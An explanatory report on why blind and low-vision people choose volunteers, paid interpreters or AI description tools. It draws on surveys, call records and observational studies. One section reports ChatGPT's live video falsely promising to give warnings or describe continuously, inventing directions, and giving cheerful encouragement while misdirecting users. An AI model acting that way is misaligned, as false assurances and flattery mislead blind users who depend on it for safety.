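# Why blind and low-vision people choose human sighted help, AI tools, or both

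## The kinds of visual help available

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or have sight loss that glasses cannot correct. A lot of everyday information appears only in visual form, such as on packaging, screens and the front of a bus. BLV people get some of it through touch, hearing and memory, and need a description for the rest. For a long time, that mostly meant sighted assistance, which is help from a person who can see, such as a relative, colleague, passer-by, volunteer or paid agent. AI description tools can now also read text aloud, describe images or answer questions about them without a human helper. A BLV person can have both kinds of help on one phone, even in one app, and choose between them for each request.

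Worldwide, 340 million people are blind or have low vision, according to Be My Eyes (2026), the company behind an app that connects them with sighted volunteers. Their sight varies widely. In *Conversations for Vision*, Lee, Reddie and colleagues (2018) interviewed eight users of a video-help service. One had 20/700 vision, which means he could make out at 20 feet what a person with standard sight can make out at 700 feet. Another could see colour and shade with her right eye. Several had been totally blind from birth, and one man had become blind at 39. A person's history of sight also affects the help they get. One of the service's agents said she talks about colour with people who lost their sight within the past few years, and more about shape with people who never saw.

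Most requests are small, but they need different kinds of help. Telling whether a bottle is shampoo or conditioner takes one sharp photo, and the answer is either right or wrong. Finding a pill that just fell on the floor takes a moving camera and a helper who keeps watching. Whether a sweater goes with a pair of pants is partly a matter of taste. Finding which door is the entrance involves walking, so the view changes with every step and a mistake can cause injury.

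### Sighted helpers

The most obvious helper is someone in the same room, who can see the whole scene rather than only what a camera shows, and can pick up an object such as a pill. But someone has to be there, and the same few people get asked repeatedly. Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a Danish furniture maker who was losing his sight, got tired of calling family and friends. Mike Buckley, chief executive of the company Wiberg started, tells this story in *Be My Eyes*, a podcast interview from Hadley, an organisation that teaches people with vision loss. The company, also called Be My Eyes, launched in 2015 and offers remote sighted assistance, meaning help from a sighted person over a live video call.

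Be My Eyes is free, and its helpers are volunteers who need no training or qualification. In March 2026 it announced that it had passed one million BLV users and ten million volunteers, in more than 150 countries and speaking more than 180 languages. About 16,000 new users were joining each month, Buckley said in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users*. Because there are ten volunteers for every user, Be My Eyes warns new volunteers in its guide that their first call may take a while to come. One million users is about 0.3% of the 340 million people, and the announcement gives no figure for how many of them still use the app.

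Aira, a Californian company, sells professional sighted help. Its agents, whom it calls visual interpreters, go through certification and a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and train in orientation and mobility, according to Aira's information sheet for employers (2024). Orientation and mobility refers to the skills BLV people learn for getting about safely, usually with a cane or guide dog. Customers, or employers and other organisations on their behalf, pay for the agents' time. Aira has only a few hundred agents, according to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026).

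An Aira agent also has more information and support than a volunteer. Besides the video, the agent sees the caller's GPS location, a map and a profile of the caller's preferences, such as how much detail they like. Lee and colleagues describe working rules that a stranger would have no reason to know. Agents stay silent while a caller crosses a street so the caller can listen for traffic. Callers who cannot speak, for instance in a lecture, signal to the camera by hand: a fist means "I won't be talking", a finger moving left to right means "read this", an OK sign asks for a description and a C shape stops it. An agent who is stuck on a biology diagram can pass the call to a colleague who knows the subject.

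The users in that study preferred Aira to Be My Eyes and cited the volunteers' lack of training as a problem. All eight were Aira customers and Aira helped recruit them, which may have biased the result. Still, the two services do differ in accountability. In another Hadley podcast episode, Jenine Stanley of Aira says people may not want a volunteer or a relative to read their health and banking papers.

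Company staff can also help. Users can contact a company's customer support through the Service Directory in the Be My Eyes app, and some companies take these calls by video, which helps when the problem involves a cable box or an error message on a screen.

### A video call from request to end

A user who needs to tell apart two bottles in a hotel shower can open Be My Eyes and press "Call a Volunteer", or ask the phone's voice assistant to do it. The app simultaneously notifies a batch of volunteers who speak the user's language, and the first to answer gets the call. It rings volunteers only between 8am and 9pm in their local time. According to Be My Eyes' *Calling a volunteer FAQ*, the app tries another batch if nobody answers, and a user who has waited a minute should hang up and start again.

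Be My Eyes' help pages give slightly different estimates of how long a volunteer usually takes to answer. The guide for new users gives an average wait of under 10 seconds, while according to *Call a sighted volunteer*, the ringing might last 15 to 30 seconds.

Once a volunteer picks up, the two people can talk, and the volunteer sees full-screen video from the user's camera. The user can't see the volunteer, and the app doesn't tell either person the other's name. The user explains the task, for example by saying "I've got two bottles here and one of them is shampoo," then holds one up and asks whether the label is visible. Often it isn't, so the volunteer gives directions such as "a little higher" or "turn it round" until the print comes into view, then reads it out. If the user leaves the app by accident, the volunteer's screen goes black until the user returns. After hanging up, the user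 marks the call as good or as having had problems. A report of abuse can get the other person blocked.

Buckley, the chief executive, told Hadley that most calls are short, that well over 90% succeed, and that bad connections cause most of the failures. These are his own figures, and he did not say what counts as success. He also described spending about 15 minutes on one call helping someone find a dog's bone in a large field.

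With smart glasses, the user says "Hey Meta, Be My Eyes" to call a volunteer, who sees the view from a camera in the frame. This leaves both of the user's hands free. Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* warns that the camera is on the left side, so an object held up in front of the right eye may be out of shot. A double tap on the glasses switches the call to the phone's camera. The volunteer cannot zoom in on the video, but can take a still picture and enlarge it.

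### AI tools in order of appearance

Text recognition came first. The software finds the shapes of letters in an image, converts them to text and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. It works very well on flat printed pages and much less well elsewhere. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues of two reading tools, Seeing AI and OrCam. The tools got every word right on printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Text recognition doesn't help with the sweater or a pill on the floor.

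Captioning apps also describe objects and scenes. In July 2017, Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free "talking camera" that describes nearby people, text and objects (iClarified, *Microsoft Launches 'Seeing AI' Talking Camera App for the Blind*, 2017). A captioning model returns a short description of a photo, but the user cannot tell it what they want to know. "A bottle on a counter" may be accurate without telling them whether the bottle is shampoo. Captions were often inaccurate too. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela's group, which used Microsoft captioning models, only 32% of 316 descriptions matched how a person would have described the scene.

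The next step was to let users ask questions about a photo. Research systems such as VizWiz had already done this with sighted crowd workers, who answered after some delay. In 2023 Be My Eyes introduced Be My AI, a feature that uses an AI model from OpenAI in place of the human helper. The user takes a picture, gets a description within four to seven seconds, according to Buckley, and can then type a question about it. For example, someone holding a menu can ask for just the vegetarian dishes. The tool also accepts pictures that other people have sent, so a BLV person can find out what is in a friend's cat photo without asking the friend.

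Even when users can ask questions, the answers are not always relevant. In October, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *AI can describe a picture* that a University of Maryland study found Be My AI often gives long answers when users need one specific detail.

Live video removed the step of taking a photo. In May 2025 Google released Gemini Live's camera feature to the general public on iPhone and Android, letting users stream video to its Gemini assistant and talk about the view as it changed (MacRumors, 2025). *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Guided Vision, a mode for BLV people that Google added on 1 October 2026. It gives spoken instructions for aiming the camera, such as "pan right", "tilt down" or "step back". Suggested uses include matching clothes and finding a dropped earbud. Google developed the mode with Aira and more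 than 1,000 of Aira's testers.

So a BLV person can now at least try to find the dropped pill without calling anyone. The door is different, because in a footnote to *September Android Drop*, which previewed the feature, Kay (2026) tells users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection.

### How a model answers a question about a picture

Be My AI and Gemini Live run on multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text or speech and reply in language. In outline, a typical model divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that represents its edges, colours, textures and parts of letters. It also converts each word or piece of a word in the question into a list of numbers. Then it calculates how strongly each of these patches and words bears on the others, which links "vegetarian" in the question to certain lines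 of the menu.

The model builds its answer one piece at a time. At each step it computes

p(next word | picture, question, answer so far),

that is, how probable each possible next word is, given everything before it. It picks a likely word, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation.

These probabilities come from the picture and from the text the model was trained on, which taught it how sentences usually go. With a sharp photo of a familiar object, the two sources agree and the answer is right. If the photo shows a pill bottle at an angle and glare covers the dose, the picture contributes little, but the model has still learned that a drug's name is usually followed by a number and then "mg". It may produce 100 or 200, both of which are plausible, in a sentence as smooth as if the label had been legible. A detail that an AI tool states as fact although it is not in the image is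 called a hallucination. Developers can train models to reply that they cannot tell, which is called abstention, but nothing in the word-by-word procedure guarantees that a model will abstain when it should.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues use a mix-up between 100mg and 200mg doses as their example of an error that is hard to notice. They had 20 blind and low-vision people use a photo-and-question app for two weeks. The model answered 22.2% of participants' follow-up questions incorrectly and abstained on another 10.8%. They note that a long, specific, human-sounding answer can also win undeserved trust, because people read those qualities as signs of reliability.

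That app ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so 22% is probably not a good estimate for the tools of late 2026. Google announced new models for Gemini Live in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*). Better models make fewer such errors, but fluency is still not evidence of accuracy, and Google warns that Guided Vision can make mistakes.

### What people can use in late 2026

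Older tools remain available alongside the newer ones. Gizmodo's *Seeing AI* lists that app for iPhone and Android, with a last update in January 2026, and also covers Lookout, a similar Google app for Android only. Guided Vision runs on phones with Android 9 or newer, wherever Gemini Live is available. Android's screen reader, which speaks what is on the display, has AI descriptions built in. Since 2025, users have also been able to ask it questions about images, as Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced.

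Human help is still growing too. Be My Eyes (2026) announced that the American mobile phone company Tracfone joined the Service Directory in August 2026, with trained specialists who answer by live video around the clock. Aira offers its human interpreters alongside Access AI, a tool that answers questions about uploaded photos and is open to anyone with a free account. Aira has also tested a live AI interpreter built on Google's Project Astra, a research prototype. A human interpreter monitored every test session and could step in, according to Aira's *Meet Project Astra*.

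Much of the recent change is in the hardware. Aira announced on its podcast that its interpreters became available through Meta's glasses in April 2026 (Aira, 2026). That September, two blindness organisations gave 20 pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to veterans with vision loss in Detroit (Lindblom, 2026). Not having to hold a phone matters a good deal to someone whose hand is already on a cane or a guide dog's harness. Be My Eyes has also announced private group calling for the glasses, which would send requests to contacts the user trusts instead of to a stranger.

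## What surveys and usage figures show about the preference

In 2023, a research centre on blindness at Mississippi State University asked blind and low-vision people whether they preferred remote help from a human or from AI, or whether it depended on what they needed. Among employed participants, 69.7% said it depended, 28.3% preferred a human and 2.0% preferred AI (McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson, 2026, *Access Technology in the Workplace Study*). The results were almost the same in a larger sample that also included job seekers, where 69.2% said it depended, 28.2% preferred a human and 2.6% preferred AI (McDonnall, *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About "Sighted" Assistance*).

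No later survey appears to have repeated the question, so a lot rests on who answered it and what they were choosing between.

The employed participants came from a study that ran four surveys between 2021 and 2024. To join, people had to be at least 21, live in the US or Canada, have a job and regularly use access technology, such as a screen reader, at work. The centre recruited them through blindness organisations, technology companies and its own newsletter and social media. In 2023, 259 of them took part. About 80% were totally blind or had very little useful sight, and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. Including job seekers, the total was 325.

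The centre asked the preference question only of people who used a remote sighted assistance app. McDonnall doesn't report how many people answered it, but 193 or 194 answered the neighbouring questions about how they used the apps. If about as many answered this one, the 2.6% who preferred AI were five people. The question also asked only about remote human helpers, so the figures don't show whether people would rather ask a partner or a colleague.

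People with very different habits can all answer "it depends", so the 69% figure doesn't measure how evenly they split their requests. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Made For Us*, Wiberg, the founder of Be My Eyes, said he calls a volunteer to set his washing machine, because a person can tell him to turn the dial a little further and then stop him at 60 degrees. For a letter or a picture in a textbook, he takes a photo and uses AI. Someone who does this would have to answer "it depends" even if they did laundry once a week and photographed ten letters a day.

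The AI option, Be My AI, was also still in beta testing. Only 46.9% of the Be My Eyes users in the larger sample had tried it, though more than 80% of the rest wanted to. Many people were probably comparing a service they knew well with one they had only heard about, or with older tools such as Seeing AI, so the 2% figure is best read as describing preferences in 2023.

### Why people praised Be My AI and still preferred a human

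Of the 70 employed users who gave the centre an opinion of Be My AI, 69 (98.6%) said something positive. More than half were openly enthusiastic, using words like "game-changer" and "revolutionary". It seems odd, then, that so few people made it their first choice.

Part of the explanation is that it is much easier for a tool to get a good review than to be preferred to a person. About 16% of the comments included something negative, such as that the tool was inconsistent or less versatile than a human assistant. Another 8.6% came from people who couldn't or wouldn't use it for work, or who preferred human help at work. Three people didn't trust its accuracy. One participant in the larger sample appreciated the detailed descriptions but would not rely on the tool for crucial tasks.

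People also compared it with earlier software. One user found it more accurate on cans and packages than "other scanners or readers", and another called it the best one yet. Neither was comparing it with a sighted person.

Some participants use AI for things they had not asked anyone to do before. One had never cared about the photos that friends and family sent, but now collects the AI descriptions as a kind of photo album. Another uses Be My AI for people-watching, and likes being able to keep asking questions without tiring anyone. Few people would call a volunteer for either of these, so a user like this can be delighted with the AI and still call volunteers as often as before.

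Some users who praised the tool compared it with people. One thought it gave more detail than some sighted people would, and another valued completing tasks with more anonymity. These comments are some evidence that even in 2023 people preferred AI for particular tasks, which a single question about overall preference can't measure.

### Preferences task by task in 2025

In the closest thing to a follow-up, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 BLV people in March 2025 for *It's trained by non-disabled people*, a study of AI tools that identify products. They asked whether participants would use AI or human assistance in each of several situations. The table gives the share who would use only one of the two "most often" or "almost always".

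| Situation | Mostly AI | Mostly human |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 69% | |
| Identifying toiletries | 67% | |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 64% | |
| Reading a medication label | 45% | |
| Checking for allergens | 37% | |
| Comparing two products | 31% | |
| Checking an expiry date | 27% | |
| Finding a particular product in a shop | | 55% |
| Browsing in a shop | | 49% |
| When safety matters most | | 53% |
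| When accuracy matters most | | 44% |

Empty cells mark shares that Garg and colleagues don't state in their text. Some people had no strong preference, so a low figure for AI doesn't mean everyone else would call a human.

Preferences vary widely within a single task area. For the same packet of food, 69% would mostly use AI to read the label, but only 27% would mostly use it to find the expiry date, probably because the product's name is big and on the front, while the date is tiny and could be anywhere. For finding products in shops, participants pointed to the time it takes to search a large space. A human can often infer where a product will be, or already knows.

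Of the 86 participants, 39 would mostly use AI for tasks involving medication. This surprised the researchers, because several AI tools warn users not to rely on them for such tasks.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, so they don't show that support for AI jumped from 2% to two-thirds. The Mississippi centre asked users of human video services for one overall preference. Garg and colleagues asked about specific situations, and only accepted people who regularly used an AI tool to describe images. Each sample tended to favour the service its members already used. Even so, half of the 2025 participants still used a remote human service at least weekly to identify products, compared with 77% who used AI that often.

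### What people use each kind of help for

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a research and advocacy organisation, ran a much bigger survey between July and October 2025, described in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,735 US adults, 1,070 with a disability and 665 without, who could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. All of them used AI at least occasionally, under a broad definition that included voice assistants such as Siri.

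*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) draws on a survey of 368 blind and low-vision people. It analyses the 290 (79%) who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Because the survey left out people who don't use AI, 79% is too high an estimate for blind and low-vision people in general.

These 290 people used the tools a lot. 51% did so at least once a day and another 36% weekly, whereas only 9% of sighted users did so daily. Almost all (93%) used AI to read text. About three-quarters used it for each of three other purposes:

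- describing photos (78%)
- describing scenes (78%)
- working out details of objects, such as what is in a can (76%)

Videos were less common, at 39%. The question covered any AI that reads text aloud, so some of the 93% may be using older text recognition software rather than a multimodal model.

AFB didn't ask whether these users would rather have had a person describe things for them. Its closest question was about sensitive documents, and the answers depended on what the tool did with the images. It also asked about technical support, and 73% of all participants preferred a human to a chatbot if they had to share private information such as an account number. Hanuschock and Silverman's figures therefore show heavy use, including by the 21% of BLV users who reported that an AI mistake had hurt them, but they don't show whether users preferred AI to human help.

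The best usage data on human help come from Aira's call records. In *Large-scale assessment of needs in low vision individuals*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed 10,022 calls that 878 paying subscribers made between October and December 2017. Two of the researchers worked for Aira. The agent who took each call put it in one of nine categories. Reading made up 35% of calls, navigation 33%, and home management, such as organising a closet or sorting food by expiry date, 16%. Social events, shopping, instructions, work, the arts and family made up the rest.

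Reading was the most common use among both AI users in 2025 and Aira callers in 2017, but the two percentages measure different things. AFB's 93% is the share of people who ever use AI to read text, however often they do it. Aira's 35% is a share of calls, so heavy users count for more, and one subscriber made 246 calls. The figures therefore don't show that AI users read nearly three times as much as Aira callers did.

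The difference is clearer for navigation. A third of Aira calls were for navigation, and about 61% of those were outdoors. Hanuschock and Silverman don't list navigation among the main uses of AI, but it is one of the features their participants wanted developers to add. Navigation calls averaged 10 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 38 seconds for reading. Multiplying the number of calls by their average length gives navigation roughly 36% of the agents' time and reading 28%.

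Subscribers with low vision made a smaller share of their calls for navigation than totally blind subscribers did (26% versus 35%) and a larger share for reading (41%). After adjusting for gender, Nguyen and colleagues found that blind subscribers called 1.68 times as often as those with low vision.

All of this predates Be My AI by more than five years, and some of the reading calls of 2017 would probably go to an AI tool now. But people still use human services for reading. In a 2024 survey of Aira's customers, 54% said they used its interpreters to read product labels and prescriptions. The survey doesn't give the number of calls, so reading calls may still have fallen.

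On *Made For Us*, Wiberg said that most volunteer calls come from inside the home, very often the kitchen, and he thought that 90% last less than three minutes. Aira's calls averaged over nine minutes. Some volunteer calls take only 15 or 20 seconds, long enough to confirm that the oven is at 200 degrees. AI tools would seem most likely to replace volunteers for short checks like this, but Be My Eyes reports the opposite trend.

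### Did volunteer calls rise after Be My AI arrived?

According to Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025), AI has increased demand for the company's volunteers. The post quotes the chief executive, Buckley, as saying on a podcast that AI sessions had "gone through the roof" and that calls to volunteers had "also gone up". He had already said on a different podcast, from the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, that calls were increasing despite the introduction of AI.

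None of these statements includes a figure for the increase. Buckley told Hadley that Be My Eyes handled "over a million" calls a year when it had 7.4 million volunteers, and later told the Federation it handled "well over a million calls a year" when it had 8.1 million. These estimates are too rough to calculate a growth rate from.

The bigger problem is that the number of users was growing quickly:

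total calls = number of users × average calls per user.

The app had 500,000 BLV sign-ups in May 2023, two months after Be My AI launched, according to a Be My Eyes timeline. By January 2025 it had more than 750,000, an increase of 50%, so the average user could have made almost a third fewer calls and the total would still have risen. By March 2026 sign-ups had doubled from the May 2023 figure, so calls per user could have nearly halved without the total falling. Sign-ups also include people who have stopped using the app, which makes the true average even harder to work out.

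Buckley can see his company's call totals, and there is little reason to doubt that they rose. The rise is decent evidence that volunteer calls didn't collapse in the first two years of Be My AI. It is weak evidence about preference, because a typical user could still have moved many requests from volunteers to AI. It is even weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, since the partnership with OpenAI brought publicity, the app arrived on Meta's glasses in late 2024, and sign-ups might have grown anyway. The post is also marketing, and it ends by offering businesses an e-book.

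A better test would take people who used the app before March 2023 and compare how often they called volunteers before and after they started using Be My AI, preferably by type of task. Be My Eyes may not be able to separate calls by task. Buckley told the Federation that it records only whether a call succeeded and not, for example, whether the caller is in an airport.

The Mississippi centre's data provide a partial outside check. Among 170 employed people who answered all four surveys, the share using a remote sighted assistance app at work was 49% in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Some people may have counted Be My AI because it is in the same app as the volunteers.

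### When preference and use differ

Survey answers about preference usually don't account for price, waiting time or whether anyone is around to help. These all affect actual requests, so people can use human help or AI tools more or less often than they would like.

*Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study of how blind people cope with product manuals, found that participants commonly combined several AI tools and turned to human support only when those failed. One participant described trying Seeing AI and Be My AI, asking further questions, and then switching to a volunteer if the instructions still didn't make sense. A count of this person's requests would show far more to AI than to volunteers, even though the problems AI couldn't solve went to a volunteer.

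In other settings, some people rely on human help but would rather not. *Perspectives From Canadian People With Visual Impairments in Everyday Environments* reports on focus groups that discussed five situations outside the home. In all five, the most common strategy was to get help from staff, volunteers or bystanders. Yet some participants said they preferred AI because it made them feel more comfortable and in control. People may ask a nearby shop assistant simply because no tool can do the job yet.

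Frequency is also a poor guide to how much people value a service, since someone might need a human only twice a month but need one badly each time. In McDonnall's larger sample, 54% of those who used remote sighted assistance apps did so about once a week or less, yet 45% of users rated the apps very important or essential to their daily lives.

### Who the surveys leave out

Almost all of these figures come from people who are unusually well placed to use technology. More than 80% of participants in Garg and colleagues' survey had a degree, and all of them used a screen reader. In the full AFB sample, which included people without disabilities, 72% had a degree and 84% had a job. More than a third of the Mississippi centre's employed participants worked for a blindness organisation, where they presumably heard about new tools early and had colleagues who could show them how to use them.

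Survey results depend partly on who was recruited. Surveys of regular AI users leave out people who tried the tools and gave up, and respondents who are practiced with a phone camera find AI more useful. Both probably make AI look more popular than it is among blind and low-vision people generally. Recruiting through a human service has the opposite effect. When Aira surveyed its customers in 2024, 89% were satisfied or very satisfied, but people who had found the service disappointing or too expensive were less likely to still be customers. Customers who pay for Aira, or whose employer pays, also find it easier to prefer human help.

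People with low vision are underrepresented in the data on human help. They made 12% of the Aira calls that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and about 20% of the Mississippi centre's 2023 participants had useful sight. Older people are also scarce. Only eight of the 86 people in Garg and colleagues' survey were 65 or over.

The surveys also come from North America. Most blind people live in low-income countries, as Wiberg pointed out on *Made For Us*. Many of them have a smartphone, he said, but few could pay $10 a month for an app. A paid interpreter may not be an option for them, leaving free AI, a volunteer who speaks their language or whoever is nearby.

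## Live help with searching, aiming the camera and finding the way

Most people in Garg and colleagues' survey preferred AI for reading a food label but a human for finding a product in a shop. A label stays still in front of the camera, while a search requires someone to keep deciding where to point the camera next, based on what has just come into view. A user who can't see the screen needs the helper to make many of these decisions.

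In principle, an AI tool with live video can help with these tasks, since it gets the same pictures as a volunteer through the same phone. Researchers in Copenhagen filmed a blind woman trying both kinds of help on the same task. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) examine the two recordings almost second by second in *(Computer) Vision in Action*.

### Looking for a stain with ChatGPT

The woman, whom the researchers call Laura, lives in Denmark. She regularly uses AI language models and has to know them well for her job. Shortly before the researchers arrived at her flat, she had spilled liquid from a water bottle on her bed and couldn't tell whether or where it had stained the blanket. Many stains feel the same as the fabric around them, so blind people often ask a sighted person to check.

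Laura started with ChatGPT's voice mode, in which the user talks to the model while it receives video from the phone. She wanted to see what the new video feature could do. She explained that she was looking for a stain and asked what ChatGPT could see. The search then settled into a cycle:

1. ChatGPT described what it saw, without advice on where to look next.
2. Laura moved the phone and pushed clothes out of the way.
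3. She asked again, for example "what about here?"
4. She held the phone still and waited for an answer.

This happened four times. On one round Laura lowered the phone for a closer look, and ChatGPT answered that the area looked clean and that she was "good to go". It didn't suggest a next step, such as trying another angle or another part of the bed. Rudaz and colleagues point out that replies like this sound like the end of a conversation, so Laura had to restart the search each time, and she didn't find the stain.

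The cycle comes largely from what triggers such a system to speak. It waits for the user to say something, then answers once they go silent. The video affects the content of the answer but can't trigger one. If the stain passed through the picture while Laura was silently moving the phone, ChatGPT couldn't interrupt her. It also couldn't change an answer halfway through. While it was telling Laura that one part of the bed looked clean, she was already moving the camera to another.

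### How the volunteer found it

Laura then called a Be My Eyes volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan. At first Morgan did no better than ChatGPT. She could see the blanket but no stain.

Then Laura's left hand, feeling its way across the bed, came into view. Morgan immediately told her to "feel around" and asked where she felt the stain, so Morgan could look there. Morgan began another sentence, broke it off, and asked Laura to wait and back up a little. She spoke because the hand had appeared, not because Laura had asked a new question, and she changed what she was saying as the hand moved.

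To get a better view, Morgan next asked Laura to move back and lay her hand flat on the blanket as a landmark. But Laura couldn't see where her hand was in the picture, so Morgan asked her to touch the phone's camera and then put her hand on the bed directly beneath it. Once Morgan confirmed that the hand was in place, Laura could feel where the camera was pointing, and they both knew the starting point for an instruction such as "right".

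Morgan then told Laura to move her hand to the right. Laura shifted her hand, her body and the phone, and Morgan said "right there" when she reached the spot. Laura scratched the fabric under her fingers, and Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot. Laura ended the call with her fingers on the stain. Hearing only that it was somewhere on the right side of the bed wouldn't have been much use for cleaning it.

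The two sessions were about equally long and had a similar number of turns, so Morgan didn't succeed simply by putting in more time.

### What two recordings can establish

The two episodes come from larger collections, one of 20 recordings of blind and sighted pairs examining objects and the other of 11 recordings of BLV people using various technologies. Some of Morgan's techniques, such as saying "right there" as a hand arrives, recur in the recordings of pairs. But Rudaz and colleagues say the collections are too small to show how common the techniques are, and they don't know how experienced Morgan was. Laura often used Be My Eyes and was just trying out ChatGPT's video feature, so she had more practice with human help.

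The order of the sessions may also have helped Morgan. Laura had already cleared clothes off the bed and checked parts of it once before Morgan answered. A fairer test would have half the participants start with a volunteer and half with the AI, and would use stains in known positions.

It also isn't clear why ChatGPT failed. Rudaz and colleagues suggest the lack of continuous adjustment may have been the reason. But the model might also have missed a faint mark in plain view, in which case better timing wouldn't have helped.

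Their more general claim doesn't depend on the sample size. Morgan reacted to what appeared on screen, which an assistant that responds only to speech cannot do, however good its vision is. They conclude that voice assistants won't surpass sighted helpers until the assistants can do this too. This seems a bit too strong, at least for a task like Laura's. An assistant with very sharp vision could ask the user to photograph the blanket in overlapping strips and then check every strip, without reacting to anything in real time. Laura would still need some way to get her hand to the stain.

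### ChatGPT's live video in nine everyday tasks

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same ChatGPT feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024, with more people and more tasks. Six blind people and two with low vision each spent two hours using it in and around a university building, accompanied by two researchers who could step in if anything became dangerous.

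Four of the nine tasks involved objects. Participants had to find out what was on a souvenir cup, tell two spice bottles apart, sort four spray bottles by brand and scent, and pick out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. The other five involved spaces. Participants looked for an umbrella in a room, stairs or a lift about 20 feet away, and a sheltered bench outdoors. They also asked about the design of an atrium and about landmarks that would help a driver find them. The researchers wanted to see how people used the tool and didn't require them to finish every task, so the study gives no success rates.

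ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the relevant print faced the camera. One man held up three chocolate bars, and it correctly picked the one with 70% cocoa. When glare hid the label on another participant's bar, ChatGPT suggested tilting the bar away from the light and then read the label. During the umbrella search, it suggested looking under the table or in a bag, which one woman found helpful.

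ChatGPT could give advice on aiming the camera, but only in reply to a question, and it gave Laura none. All eight participants tried and failed to make it describe things continuously. One man told it that he was going to rotate a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It said it would, but it stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round.

Another man suspected that ChatGPT wasn't watching continuously and asked it about this. It replied that it could describe what it saw as he moved, without specific questions. It gave him one description and then went quiet as he panned around the room. A woman looking for the umbrella asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before ChatGPT located it.

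An assistant's false assurance that it will give warnings is arguably a bigger problem than its failure to give them. Users who know that it can't give warnings will keep checking with a cane or by asking. But if it has agreed to mention obstacles, as one participant asked it to, they may take silence to mean the way is clear. ChatGPT showed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the text disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it out.

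ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or vague. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, and when she asked why, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also kept poor track of people's movements. During the umbrella search it sent participants back to places they had already checked, and outdoors it told one person to turn around after they had already done so.

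ChatGPT often gave cheerful encouragement, such as "You're almost there!", while sending people the wrong way. One participant worried that a blind person might hear this just before stepping off an edge. ChatGPT also repeatedly asked people whether they could see any signs or doors, and several participants found that telling it they were blind made little difference.

Participants got more out of the tool when they combined it with their own skills. In hallways, those with a cane seldom asked about obstacles, which the cane would find, and asked about signs and lifts instead. One woman with some sight in her left eye couldn't make out a building's glass doors and asked for another landmark. ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area. She followed the light while listening for people coming in, and reached the entrance.

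Hands-on tasks cause similar problems. Participants in *Lost in Instructions* found that AI tools often didn't explain which side of a part was the front or the top, or how two parts fitted together. Be My AI's instruction to "turn the knob" is enough for someone who can see whether the knob has ended up in the right place. Participants who asked for clarification often got the same answer again or an invented one, and some had to take the product apart and start again. A volunteer on a video call can watch the knob for them, as with Wiberg's washing machine.

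### Guiding someone who is walking

Human helpers can watch and interrupt, but guiding a walker remotely is hard for them too. Lee and colleagues interviewed four Aira agents, who all said the biggest challenge in navigation was giving callers enough information while the surroundings kept changing. One said some callers walk faster than sighted people and that he needs them to slow down.

How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the walker's speed and on several delays:

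distance = walking speed × (video delay + time to notice + time to speak + time to react).

Suppose a caller is walking towards a trash can at 1.5 metres per second. If the video arrives half a second late, the agent takes one second to notice the can and two to describe it, and the caller takes half a second to react, the caller will have walked six metres in those four seconds. The numbers are only illustrative, but delays like this explain what agents choose to describe and when. One agent said that with fast walkers she talks faster and describes things much further ahead. On a crowded street, agents concentrate on obstacles, and when a caller is in a hurry, they give directions and skip most of the scenery.

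Agents can't always tell in advance how much to leave out. According to one caller's profile, he liked a lot of description, so his agent gave him a lot as he walked down the street. He told the agent to stop because so much detail was confusing him.

A guide who is there in person can avoid part of this problem. The blind person usually holds the guide's arm and can feel a turn or a step without being told. Rudaz and colleagues note that a remote helper can't use touch.

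This difference probably matters most at street crossings, because Aira requires its agents to stay silent there. The company sees the rule partly as a way to respect callers' independence and training. One agent told Lee and colleagues that he had twice watched a confused guide dog pull someone into the middle of an intersection, with cars screeching past, and was not allowed to speak. A guide walking beside the caller could have taken their arm. The rule may well prevent more accidents than it causes, but it leaves callers without remote help at one of the most dangerous points of a walk.

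Lee and colleagues based this on interviews. They didn't time any walks or include in-person guides, so the study identifies weaknesses of remote guidance but doesn't show how much slower or less safe it is than in-person guidance. Measuring that would take a trial in which the same people walked comparable routes with each kind of guide.

Remote guides still have some advantages over the ChatGPT feature. Chang and colleagues contrast it with the guides studied earlier by Kamikubo and colleagues. Those guides described unfamiliar surroundings so that users knew what to expect, and made it clear when they were less confident. But one of Chang's participants liked that ChatGPT had none of the delays and glitches of remote human help. Software might also do some of a human agent's work.

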